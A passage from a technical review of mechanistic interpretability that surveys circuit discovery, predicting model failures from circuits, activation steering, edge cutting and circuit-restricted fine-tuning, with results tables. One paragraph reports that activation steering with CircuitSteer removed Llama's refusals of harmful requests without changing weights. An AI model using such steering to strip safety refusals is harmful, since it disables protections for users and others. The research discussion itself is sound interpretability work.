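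An edit based on a combined circuit could fix one variant and miss another, or change connections that the faulty variant doesn't use. Rai and colleagues propose scoring every connection on each example, clustering examples with similar scores, and finding a circuit for each cluster. This method completely separated different tasks and mostly separated the variants in the seven pairs that failed to transfer. In four of these pairs, the resulting circuits clearly explained different variants. For the other pairs, the method was not consistently better than splitting the examples at random.

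For comparisons within a task, they also set the number of groups in advance, which an editor usually wouldn't know. The clusters are therefore best treated as suggestions to test. An editor who already suspects a difference, for example between two-person and three-person sentences, can test transfer between those groups without clustering.

### A checklist before editing

The order matters because the first two steps determine which circuit the later ones test.

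1. **Define the change.** Decide what the edit should alter and what it should preserve, then choose an ablation that removes the first and keeps the second.
2. **Separate the inputs.** Find a circuit for each important variant of the task, including the inputs on which the model fails, and test each circuit on the other variants.
3. **Repeat the discovery.** Use new samples and a second method, and patch any disputed components directly.
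4. **Test faithfulness prompt by prompt.** Use at least two kinds of ablation and look at the spread of scores as well as the average.
5. **Test necessity and look for backups.** Compare the circuit with a matched random control, then ablate it together with any later components that compensate.
6. **Test specificity.** Ablate the circuit on the tasks that the edit must not harm. If they suffer as much as the target task, edit something smaller than whole components or include those tasks in the training objective.

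## Predicting a model's failures from its circuit

Ablation and patching test how a model responds when researchers change its components. A good description of a circuit should also let researchers predict how the model responds to new inputs. For example, if some heads detect repeated names, someone who knows the circuit should be able to write a sentence whose unusual pattern of repeats misleads the model, without running the model first. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers rarely judge interpretations this way and more often predict the effects of interventions.

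An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a model fail. Researchers can find one by trial and error, so finding one is weak evidence that a circuit description is right. The evidence is stronger if they use the description to derive both the failing input and similar inputs that the model should handle correctly. So far they have mostly done this on toy tasks with short prompts and a single correct token.

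### Repeating the other name

The IOI circuit steers the model away from repeated names, so Wang and colleagues reasoned that repeating "Mary" as well as "John" should weaken the model's preference for the right answer, "Mary". They inserted a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", after the prompt introduces the two names and before John gives her something. The sentence came from a list of five, all unrelated to the rest of the prompt, and did not change the right answer.

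An extra sentence might cause errors just by lengthening the prompt. To control for this, Wang and colleagues used the same templates but put the subject in the middle sentence ("John had a good day"), so that "John" occurred three times and "Mary" once.

| Prompts | Mean logit difference | Probability of the right name | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 0.49 | 0.7% |
| Extra "John" (control) | 3.64 | 0.59 | 0.4% |
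| Extra "Mary" | 1.23 | 0.36 | 23.4% |

The control sentences caused no harm, so the damage comes from repeating "Mary" and not from the extra text. But the prediction was right only about the direction of the effect, not its size. Wang and colleagues summarise the circuit as an algorithm that lists the names, removes any that occur twice and outputs the one that remains. If the model followed this algorithm exactly, no name would remain when both are repeated, and it would choose about equally between them. Instead, it still preferred the right name in more than three quarters of the prompts.

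Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the examples are simple enough to find without the circuit, given enough effort, and that they didn't fully understand how the failure happens. On these prompts the S-Inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", a pattern that never arose in the sentences they used to analyse the circuit.

### Tracing acronym errors to a head

García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked in the opposite direction. They found failures by automated search and then used a circuit to explain them. They prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "The Chief Executive Officer (CE" and studied only its prediction of the acronym's third letter, here "O".

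To find the circuit, the researchers replaced each attention head's output with its output on a prompt that had a different third word. Heads 8.11, 9.9 and 10.10 mattered most, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head within it. Further experiments suggested that these heads attend to the third word and copy its first letter.

García-Carrasco and colleagues then searched for third words that the model gets wrong. Gradient descent can't operate on words directly, so the search adjusts the word's embedding. At each step, it finds the real noun whose embedding is nearest to the adjusted one, computes how to change the noun's embedding to make the wrong letter more likely, and applies that change to the adjusted embedding. The result is always an ordinary noun. They repeated the search until they had 1,000 misclassified acronyms.

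By their measure, words beginning with A were 6 times more likely to appear in this set than in the original data, and words beginning with S were 3 times more likely. These figures don't translate directly into error rates, because they also depend on which nouns the search tends to reach.

To trace the errors, García-Carrasco and colleagues measured each head's direct effect on the correct letter's logit relative to its competitors. On the misclassified A words, all three heads lowered this relative logit, head 10.10 much more than the others. Head 10.10 promoted "Q" instead. The result was the same for the S words.

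This diagnosis is specific, but it tests circuit knowledge less directly than the IOI example does. The search used gradients from the whole model and would have worked without knowledge of the circuit. Knowing that some heads copy initials also gives no reason to expect A and S to cause errors. Direct contributions don't show whether the errors would disappear if head 10.10 stopped promoting "Q", since later components might compensate. García-Carrasco and colleagues did not repair the fault and left ways of reducing such vulnerabilities to future work.

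### Counting brackets in a sparse model

Predictions are easier to make from a circuit that researchers can describe down to individual weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

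For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers trained a mask to find the smallest set of neurons and channels (individual dimensions of the residual stream or of an attention head) that could do the task with everything else mean-ablated. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models with similar training loss. Ablating a circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on that circuit's task.

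In one task, the model has to close a flat list with "]" and a nested list with "]]". Gao and colleagues were "reasonably confident" that it does this in three steps:

1. The embedding of an opening bracket activates a few channels that act as bracket detectors.
2. An attention head in layer 2 attends about equally to every token so far, so its output is the *average* of the detector's activation over the context. It writes this average to a single residual-stream channel, which represents nesting depth.
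3. A head in layer 4 reads that channel and acts as a threshold, promoting "]]" only when the value is high enough.

An average is a poor substitute for a count because it also depends on the length of the text. The illustration below uses invented numbers. The detector outputs 1 for each opening bracket and 0 for any other token, and the threshold is 0.15.

| Context | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
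|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | "]", correct |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | "]]", correct |
| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | "]]", wrong |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | "]", wrong |

Gao and colleagues confirmed both kinds of failure in the trained model. It closed a flat list with "]]" when a code comment contained unmatched opening brackets. It also predicted "]" for a very long nested list, even with no part of the model ablated, and this error closely followed the activation of the nesting-depth channel. Because the error agreed with an internal quantity, this test is more demanding than the IOI one, where only the direction of the effect was predictable.

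Gao and colleagues report that dense models of similar ability also fail on long lists. They don't report the same for the misleading comment. The shared failure suggests that the weakness isn't peculiar to sparse models, but it doesn't establish that dense models also average their brackets. A small model could fail on long lists for other reasons, and ruling these out would require finding the corresponding circuit in a dense model.

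### Bridges to dense models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the most capable models. They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain and control an existing dense one.

They trained a sparse model alongside "bridges" that translate between its activations and the dense model's before every attention layer and MLP block. One part of each bridge converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a linear map converts them back. Training includes runs that start in one model and finish in the other, and penalises any difference between those runs' predictions and the dense model's. The sparse model should then do roughly the same computation as the dense model at each layer.

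A bridge lets researchers use an interpretable channel in the sparse model to change the dense model's activations. They calculate how the channel's activation would differ on another input, translate that difference through the bridge, and add the result to the dense model's activations at an adjustable strength.

Gao and colleagues tried this with two channels in a 4-layer model. The first channel distinguishes single from double quotation marks. In a prompt with a string that opened with a double quote, changing this channel steeply increased the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote. The second channel identifies lines of code that should end in a colon. Changing it after "return True" made a colon more likely, but the effect was weaker.

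Both inference-time interventions pushed the model towards an answer that was wrong for its prompt. They are early evidence that a description of a sparse model can help control a dense one. Gao and colleagues selected both channels by hand, and they did not use a bridge to correct the bracket failures.

Sparse models could also make it easier to go from a circuit to a weight edit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, which is not the case in dense models. Someone editing the model might then be able to predict what changing one weight would do.

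### When the circuit and the model disagree

In the IOI and bracket experiments, the model fails and the circuit description explains why. On other inputs, the model answers correctly but the circuit, run on its own, does not. The model needs no repair for these inputs, because the circuit's failure comes from a gap in the circuit description.

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the inputs on which three published circuits differ most from their full models. Two of the circuits are in GPT-2 small. One is the IOI circuit, and the other completes a phrase such as "lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. The third is in a 4-layer model without MLP blocks and predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation.

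For each circuit, they took 1 million pairs of inputs. They ran the model on one input from each pair, replacing all activations outside the circuit with those from the other input. They then compared the circuit's predictions with the full model's using the KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they diverge.

In one version of the test, the two inputs differed only in the details relevant to the task, as in the original studies. For IOI, the names differed but the object and place were the same. In a harsher version, any two inputs for the task could be paired.

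| Circuit | Matched pairs, mean | Matched pairs, maximum | Any pairs, mean | Any pairs, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Parameter names | 1.38 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

The matched pairs are closer to what the original studies claimed. For IOI, 99% of them had a divergence below 2.5, so the circuit usually behaved much like the model, but the exceptions were severe. In one prompt, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house, and Jacob then gives a necklace to someone. The model correctly predicted "Stephen", while the circuit confidently predicted "Jacob". The later-year circuit's most likely answers were all valid, even on its ten worst matched pairs.

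The IOI circuit did especially badly on sentences about romantic objects. Seven of the ten worst matched pairs mention a kiss or a necklace, although the dataset has eight possible objects. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso speculate that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. That can't be the whole explanation, because all ten pairs share the wording "had a lot of fun at the", and two are about a basketball.

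The isolated circuit can also perform better than the full model. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran the IOI circuit on its own in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using sentences with a repeated "Mary", much like those Wang and colleagues had used to make the full model fail. The table shows mean logit differences.

| Occurrences of "Mary" | Full model | IOI circuit alone |
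|---|---|---|
| 1 (original sentences) | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The full model got worse with each repeat, while the circuit remained nearly perfect. Nainani and colleagues traced the difference to the ablation. In the original sentences, only the second "John" activates the heads that detect repeats, so the published circuit includes only the paths that start there. In the new sentences, the second "Mary" also produces a repeat signal, but ablating everything outside the circuit removes it, so the S-Inhibition heads receive only the signal against "John". In the full model, one of these heads (8.6) splits its attention between the two repeated names.

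Someone who tested the isolated circuit on these sentences would therefore have predicted no failure. The successful prediction came from understanding what the heads do and working out what else would trigger them. But such reasoning can also give wrong predictions. When "Mary" occurred three times and "John" twice, Nainani and colleagues expected the algorithm to suppress "Mary" and output "John", but the model still favoured "Mary" on average.

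A new search for circuits on these sentences recovered every head of the original circuit, plus extra connections from the added names. Someone editing the model could therefore have had the right list of heads and still missed the connections that cause the error.

### From predicting a failure to removing it

A correct prediction is evidence about what a model computes, but it doesn't show that changing a particular component would change the behaviour. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with 270 small transformers trained to classify strings of parentheses. Every training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A model could therefore classify them all correctly by checking the nesting or just by comparing the totals. The two rules give different answers for a string such as ")()(", which has equal totals but is wrongly nested.

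In some models, an attention head distinguished positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones from other positions. Models with a head that did this on familiar strings usually applied the nesting rule to new strings, so the head was a useful predictor. But when Li and colleagues ablated these heads, they found that some types suppressed the nesting rule, so ablating one to remove the rule would have strengthened it. In a second task, turning statements into questions, a similar attention pattern also predicted which rule a model would follow, but ablation did not change the model's behaviour on new inputs.

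*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) identifies the mechanism a model uses when it answers correctly, then predicts whether the model will answer a new kind of input correctly by checking whether it uses the same mechanism there. A developer could use this check to flag doubtful answers without changing the model. Li and colleagues report that features with a causal role predicted errors better than features without one.

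Some failures may be undetectable on familiar inputs. A few of Li and colleagues' one-layer models judged new strings by their first symbol alone, a rule that could not have produced their accuracy of at least 99% on familiar strings. Li and colleagues suspect the cause was a circuit left over from early in training, which the models had learned to suppress only on familiar inputs. A circuit found using those inputs could easily omit it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) also describes failures to generalise as a significant challenge for current interpretability to detect.

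Even an accurate causal explanation of a failure may not provide a repair. In the bracket illustration, the short flat list and the long nested list both have an average of 0.10, so no threshold can classify both correctly. A repair would have to make the model count brackets or correct for the length of the context, neither of which the existing circuit does. Similarly, when both names in the IOI task occur twice, detecting repeats can't identify the right one, and the model needs another way to tell who is giving the drink.

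The acronym fault looks more local, since one head, 10.10, promotes the wrong letter, "Q". But weakening that head could also affect how the model copies names, because two of the three acronym heads belong to the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues list head 10.10 among the Backup Name Movers and head 9.9 among the Name Movers.

If a repair requires further training, the prediction still helps in choosing the data. For IOI, it identifies sentences with an extra "Mary", on which the model should improve, and closely matched sentences with an extra "John", on which it should stay as accurate as before.

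## Changing behaviour while the model runs

After finding the step of a circuit that fails, researchers still need to test whether fixing it would correct the answer. They can do this quickly with an inference-time intervention, supplying the missing signal while the model runs and seeing whether the output improves. Operators can also use such interventions to suppress a behaviour in a deployed model. Researchers have tried these interventions on whole attention heads, single connections between components, and SAE features.

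### Redirecting four attention heads

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) used knowledge of the IOI circuit to correct errors on a different task, Colored Objects. Each prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. A solved example comes first, to show that the answer should be a colour. GPT-2 medium, which has 384 attention heads, always named one of the three listed colours but chose the right one in only 49.6% of 1,000 prompts. Guessing among the three would be right about 33% of the time.

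To find the cause, Merullo and colleagues traced both tasks with path patching. They found that GPT-2 medium has an IOI circuit much like the one in GPT-2 small, and that both tasks use 25 of the 32 most important heads (78%). In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word, and mover heads at the end of the prompt copy one item from a list.

The tasks differ in how the mover heads find the right item. In IOI, S-Inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated name. In Colored Objects, "content gatherer" heads carry information about which object the question mentions. When Merullo and colleagues stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%. Doing this to three random heads from the same layers left it at 49.9%.

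The S-Inhibition heads were still active in Colored Objects but did not help. They spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the solved example, so they did not single out the wrong colours. Replacing their outputs with those from another prompt improved the logit difference by 1–3%. A negative mover head, which lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, put most of its attention on the first token of the prompt.

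The model therefore had components that could reject wrong answers, but those components didn't receive the right signal. Merullo and colleagues supplied it by overriding the attention of three S-Inhibition heads and the negative mover. At the last token, they forced each head to give half its attention to each of the two wrong colours.

| Heads redirected | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover | 78.1% |
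| Three S-Inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The experiment tests a diagnosis, and the intervention caused no new mistakes. But nobody could use it as it stands to answer new questions, because they would already need to know which two colours are wrong, and therefore which one is right. Pointing the negative mover at the wrong colours is also close to lowering their scores by hand.

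The behaviour of later heads is better evidence for the diagnosis. After the change to the S-Inhibition heads, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours (by 8.7 percentage points on average) and slightly more to the right one. Their contribution to the right answer's logit roughly tripled. The IOI circuit predicts this response, although Merullo and colleagues describe no control in which they changed random heads the same way.

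They suspect that GPT-2 medium can't do this by itself because information about the question may arrive too late for the S-Inhibition heads to use. The content gatherers are in layers 11–13, and the S-Inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13. If so, a permanent repair would have to make the information available earlier, and editing only the S-Inhibition heads might not be enough.

The list of heads also doesn't carry over to larger models. Of the ten most important heads for each task, five were the same in GPT-2 large and none in GPT-2 XL, although many still had similar roles. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) likewise warns against assuming that components found on one task will work for another.

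### Choosing heads without a circuit

The truthfulness method that Wang and Veitch tested comes from *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), and it traces no circuit. It needs only probes, trained on questions with answers labelled as true or false, to select the heads. While the model writes, it shifts each selected head's output:

$$
\mathbf{o}_h' = \mathbf{o}_h + \alpha \mathbf{v}_h
$$

Here **o**<sub>h</sub> is the output of head *h*, **v**<sub>h</sub> is the direction associated with true answers and α is the strength. *REAL* (2025) describes this as the usual procedure for head-level steering. *LocUS* (2026) points out that the user still has to choose the number of heads and the strength, by hand or by trying many values.

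Unlike the Colored Objects repair, this method doesn't require knowing the right answer to each prompt. It uses the same vector in every run, so it suits a general tendency such as truthfulness but could not direct a head to "black" in one prompt and "yellow" in the next. Its success also doesn't show where the model represents truthfulness, given Wang and Veitch's results with random heads.

Adding a vector may have little effect on where heads attend. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) found that vectors that change whether a model refuses a request act through a shared circuit, even when they are computed in different ways. Freezing the attention patterns in every layer changed performance by only 8.83%, so the vectors acted mainly through the information that heads copy and through MLP blocks. An operator who wants to change where heads attend may have to alter attention directly.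 *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation* (2026) adds vectors and also adjusts the attention scores of heads in a discovered circuit.

### Cutting a few connections

Changing a whole head affects everything that uses its output. In *Circuit Breaking*, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) instead removed single connections to make GPT-2 small produce less toxic text. They represented the model as 158 nodes joined by 11,611 edges. Hanna and colleagues counted more edges in the same model because they treated a head's query, key and value inputs separately.

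Circuit discovery usually looks for a set of edges that is sufficient for a behaviour. Li and colleagues looked for a set whose removal breaks it, much as closing a few bridges can cut off a town without anyone mapping every road. They chose the set of edges *E* to ablate by minimising

$$
\mathcal{L}(G_{-E}, D_{\text{train}}) - \alpha\,\mathcal{L}(G_{-E}, D_{\text{toxic}}) + \lambda R(E)
$$

*G*<sub>−E</sub> is the model without those edges, and ℒ is its next-token prediction loss. The first term preserves performance on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. The second rewards poor prediction of toxic posts from the 4chan forum, and the third penalises cutting many edges. The constants α and λ set the balance between the terms, and λ grows during training.

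They chose which edges to cut by training a mask over the edges, as learned-mask discovery methods do. Each edge has a switch, *w*. During training, the component an edge feeds into receives *w* times the normal signal plus (1 − *w*) times its ablated value. The finished mask cut 12 edges with zero ablation and 84 with mean ablation.

They compared the results with three ways of changing the weights. Gradient ascent trains the model only to predict toxic text badly. Joint fine-tuning uses the first two terms of the objective above. Task arithmetic trains a copy of the model on toxic text and subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. In the table, toxicity is a classifier's score from 0 to 1 for the model's continuations of toxic prompts. The second column covers only prompts where the original model's continuation scored above 0.9.

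| Method | Toxicity | Toxicity, worst prompts | Loss on toxic text | Loss on ordinary text | Same, after toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.95 | 4.26 | 4.62 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.015 | 0.013 | 21.34 | 15.29 | 18.42 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.351 | 0.631 | 5.36 | 4.43 | 4.73 |
| Joint fine-tuning | 0.009 | 0.008 | 11.82 | 4.24 | 7.40 |
| 12 edges cut | 0.328 | 0.567 | 5.03 | 4.28 | 4.62 |
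| 84 edges cut | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.90 | 4.18 | 4.52 |

Cutting edges had almost no side effects by these measures. Joint fine-tuning removed nearly all the toxicity, but the model then predicted ordinary text badly whenever toxic text came before it. This is a serious failure because someone moderating a forum would need a model that can still respond sensibly to an abusive message.

The benefit is also limited. With 84 edges cut, the worst prompts still produced text with an average toxicity of 0.441. Li and colleagues define removing a behaviour as giving the model a high loss on examples of it, but the loss on toxic text barely changed, and it fell slightly with 84 edges cut. The model became less likely to write toxic text but could predict it as well as before. The paper doesn't compare the learned edges with matched random ones.

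Li and colleagues prefer cutting edges to fine-tuning for two reasons. First, ordinary web text contains some toxic passages, so parts of the objective conflict, and a model with millions of adjustable weights could satisfy it by memorising the toxic examples. A mask over 11,611 edges has far less capacity to do this. Second, cutting edges leaves the remaining computation in place, so earlier findings about the model's circuits are more likely to stay valid.

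### Removing features that a person judges irrelevant

The methods above need examples that separate good behaviour from bad. Sometimes no such examples exist, because a misleading signal always accompanies the right one in the data. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) introduced SHIFT, which uses human judgement instead.

To apply SHIFT, researchers first train sparse autoencoders on the model's activations. They then use gradients to estimate each feature's effect on the output, much as attribution patching does, and select the features with large effects. A person inspects what activates each selected feature and ablates those they judge irrelevant to the task.

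Marks and colleagues tested this on a classifier that reads a biography and decides whether the person is a professor or a nurse. They chose training data in which gender predicted profession perfectly, so a classifier could do well by detecting gender alone, and nothing in the data would reveal the mistake. Someone reading a list of features can still see that a feature for female pronouns shouldn't affect the decision.

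They then tested the classifier on data in which gender and profession were unrelated. They measured accuracy on profession, accuracy on gender (which should be no better than chance) and worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Overall accuracy can hide poor results for some of these groups. If all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses women, a classifier that used only gender would score 50% on profession overall, but 0% on female professors and male nurses.

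The baselines included concept bottleneck probing, which classifies text through a set of named concepts, and an "oracle" trained on balanced data. Marks and colleagues report that SHIFT matched the oracle's performance without using balanced data. This is the clearest advantage of circuit knowledge among these interventions, since nothing in the biased data would lead ordinary fine-tuning to favour profession over gender.

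The result depends on a person being able to interpret the features and recognise the misleading signal. Gender is easy to recognise in a biography, but a reviewer could miss a signal that is spread over many features or that the autoencoder fails to capture. The reviewer also has to know which information should count, which is disputed in many tasks.

Feature interventions can also replace one step in a chain of reasoning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another on a single prompt. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Texas linked "Dallas" to the answer, "Austin". When they suppressed those features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

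Attribution graphs describe a replacement model, in which more interpretable features stand in for the MLP blocks. Error terms in the graph account for whatever the features miss. The method also takes attention patterns from the original run without explaining them, so a graph can omit why a head attended to a particular word. Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Because of these gaps, they tested their explanations by intervening on the original model. Even a confirmed graph covers only one prompt, so anyone editing the model would have to check separately whether the same features do the same job in others.

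### Whether a circuit finds better places to steer

Finding a circuit takes effort, so it should lead to better interventions than an easier way of choosing components. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) compared the two on a simple coding error. They had seven models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, complete lines of Python that needed one to four closing parentheses. Every model managed one and two, but all four GPT-2 models scored 0% on lines that needed four.

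Rai and colleagues projected each component's output onto the vocabulary to see which token it promoted. Many components promoted the right number of parentheses in only one of the four cases, while a few were reliable across several. One head in CodeLlama-7b was right almost 100% of the time, compared with 96% for the whole model. The researchers inferred that the models fail because unreliable components outweigh reliable ones.

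Their method, RASteer, ranks heads by how many of the four cases they get right at least 70% of the time. It breaks ties by F1 score, which combines how often a head promotes the right token with how rarely it promotes wrong ones. It multiplies the outputs of the top heads by a constant between 1.1 and 2. For comparison, Rai and colleagues also ranked heads by their importance in circuits found with activation patching and amplified the top ones the same way.

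RASteer raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to nearly 100% by amplifying ten attention heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, choosing the heads by circuit ranking worked about as well. In GPT-2 small, medium and large, circuit ranking failed on the task with four parentheses even with 60 heads, and accuracy fell as the researchers amplified more heads.

The failure seems to come from amplifying heads that do intermediate work. In GPT-2 medium, amplifying RASteer's top ten heads gave almost perfect accuracy. Also amplifying five circuit heads that operate at earlier tokens, and so can't affect the answer directly, reduced accuracy to 4%. A head can be essential at its normal strength but harmful when amplified, so knowing that a component belongs to a circuit isn't enough to decide whether to strengthen or weaken it.

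The heads RASteer chooses aren't uniquely important either. In Pythia-6.9b, amplifying four of them brought accuracy to nearly 100%, and so did amplifying four other heads from the circuit ranking. The side effects were small when Rai and colleagues amplified 20 heads and tested the models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. CodeLlama solved one problem fewer, Pythia one more and Llama 2 nine more. The parentheses prompts were synthetic and followed a fixed template, which Rai and colleagues acknowledge may exaggerate the benefit.

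Amplification can only strengthen an ability that some component already has. It raised Pythia's multiplication accuracy from 14.4% to 34.7% but left GPT-2 XL's addition accuracy at 0%.

In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) compared circuit-based steering with simpler methods on broader behaviours. They linked SAE features in neighbouring layers if the features were active on the same inputs and pointed in similar directions, and kept the links that were more common in examples of the target behaviour. They then averaged the linked features' directions in each layer and added the result to the residual stream. These links only approximate causal influence, so "circuit" has a looser meaning here than in IOI.

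The table shows how far three methods reduced the probability of each behaviour. ITI is Inference-Time Intervention with 20 heads, and the last column gives results for adding one vector at a single layer. A dash means that no setting of the method reduced the probability by at least 0.02 while keeping perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is, between 0.01 and 1.5 times its original value.

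| Behaviour | Model | CircuitSteer | ITI | One layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, web prompts | Gemma 2 2B | 0.113 | 0.119 | 0.022 |
| Toxicity, web prompts | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.128 | – | 0.090 |
| Toxicity, comments | Gemma 2 2B | 0.072 | 0.027 | – |
| Toxicity, comments | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.034 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| Anger | Gemma 2 2B | 0.135 | 0.230 | 0.046 |
| Anger | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.091 | – | 0.023 |
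| Sycophancy | Gemma 2 2B | 0.057 | – | – |
| Sycophancy | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.156 | 0.356 | – |

CircuitSteer was the only one of nine methods to meet both conditions in all eight cases, but it produced the largest reduction in only three of them, while ITI did so in four. This suggests that choosing sites from feature links makes steering more reliable but doesn't make its effect larger. The test was small, with 100 prompts for each dataset, and the fluency condition was lenient. In one experiment, CircuitSteer's text counted as fluent even though its perplexity had fallen to 12% of its original value, and very low perplexity can be a sign of repetition.

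Saadatinia and colleagues also tested which parts of their method, CircuitSteer, matter. At one fixed strength, steering a single layer reduced Llama's sycophancy more than the full method did (0.193 against 0.128) and changed its perplexity less. For sycophancy in Gemma, only the full method produced acceptable text. When they added ordinary steering vectors at the same layers, the text got worse and the steering effect didn't increase, so the number of layers alone doesn't explain the results.

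Other methods that take little compute may also choose good sites. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) found that the best layer varies greatly between concepts, so a method that always steers the same layer can look worse than it is. A simple statistic, how closely the differences between paired examples point in the same direction, predicted good layers before any steering. A fair test of circuit-chosen sites should therefore compare them with a simpler method that can choose its layer for each concept.

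Circuits have a better record on narrow tasks with a known mechanism. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports that steering along directions from the IOI circuit changed GPT-2 small's answers about as much as activation patching did. The toolkit by Seth and colleagues can add steering vectors at the highest-scoring components of any circuit it finds, but their paper doesn't evaluate this feature.

### Choosing between a temporary and a permanent change

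Changing the weights can reproduce some of these interventions exactly. Multiplying a head's output by 1.5 at every token gives the same result as multiplying its output matrix by 1.5. Adding the same vector at every token is the same as adding a bias to the layer. Other interventions depend on the input in ways that the existing weights can't reproduce.

| Intervention | Work for each token | Exact weight edit |
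|---|---|---|
| Amplify chosen heads | one multiplication per output value | scale the heads' output matrices |
| Add a fixed vector | one addition per site | add a bias |
| Cut edges | adjust the input of each receiving component | none in general, because components share the residual stream |
| Ablate SAE features | calculate each feature's activation and subtract it | none in general |
| Force heads to attend to wrong answers | identify the wrong answers and override attention | none |

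For the first two rows, an operator can use either form. The inference-time version is easier to reverse, because the operator can change its strength or switch it off between requests without loading another checkpoint. This is useful while side effects are still uncertain, because the operator can run the same prompts through the same model with and without the change.

Changing behaviour while the model runs usually adds little computation. CircuitSteer adds one stored vector in each layer it changes, which is negligible next to the layer's matrix multiplications. Finding the site takes more work, especially if a person has to inspect features, but a permanent edit requires the same work. The main practical burden is that the serving software must give access to activations, and someone must maintain that code. The vectors are also specific to one checkpoint, so the operator should recompute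 or at least retest them after further training.

Being able to apply a change only when it is needed can be a stronger reason to keep it out of the weights. Strong steering with CircuitSteer lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, from 46% to 43% in Gemma and from 67.2% to 64.1% in Llama. An operator who steered only the conversations that needed it would avoid this loss in all the others. Such losses are likely with many targets, because whole-component circuits are rarely specific to one task. But selective steering requires a detector, and the intervention fails whenever the detector does. Rai and colleagues amplified heads at every token because they could not know in advance where a closing parenthesis would be due.

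Control of the serving code matters most when the change is a restriction. A company that runs its own model can enforce an intervention on every user, but once it publishes the weights, users can run the model without that intervention or add their own. Saadatinia and colleagues used CircuitSteer to reduce Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests from 89% to 0% without changing any weights. Customers who reach a model only through someone else's interface usually can't intervene on its activations at all.

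A developer who wants a repair to keep working when the model runs on someone else's servers has to build it into the weights. This is simple if the repair is a fixed multiplier or vector. The repair for the Colored Objects task would require training, because the model itself would have to learn which colours are wrong.

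## Repairing a circuit by training only its weights

When researchers have to train a repair into the weights, as they would for Colored Objects, they can use a circuit to restrict the training to the components involved. They usually find those components, freeze every other weight, and train on examples of the desired behaviour. Researchers either freeze weights by setting their gradients to zero or attach LoRA matrices only to the chosen components.

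Guo and colleagues took this approach when they trained only the layers that look up facts. In 2024, Chen and colleagues applied it to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Their method, pinpoint tuning, fine-tunes only the small share of components that most affect the behaviour.

A model may improve after such training for reasons unrelated to the circuit. The same examples might have produced the same improvement with every weight free to change. Training any small set of weights might also have worked, because a restricted update has less room to overfit or disturb other abilities. To separate these explanations, researchers need to compare circuit-only training with two other runs on the same data, one that trains every weight and one that trains a random set of components of equal size, but not every study includes both.

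### Finding the word where a solution goes wrong

Most circuit discovery methods need a single next token to score. A written solution to a maths problem has dozens of tokens, and most of them don't affect whether the answer is right. In *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025) therefore first found the token at which a solution goes wrong. They used GSM-Symbolic, a set of 100 templates for school word problems, each filled in with 50 different sets of names and numbers.

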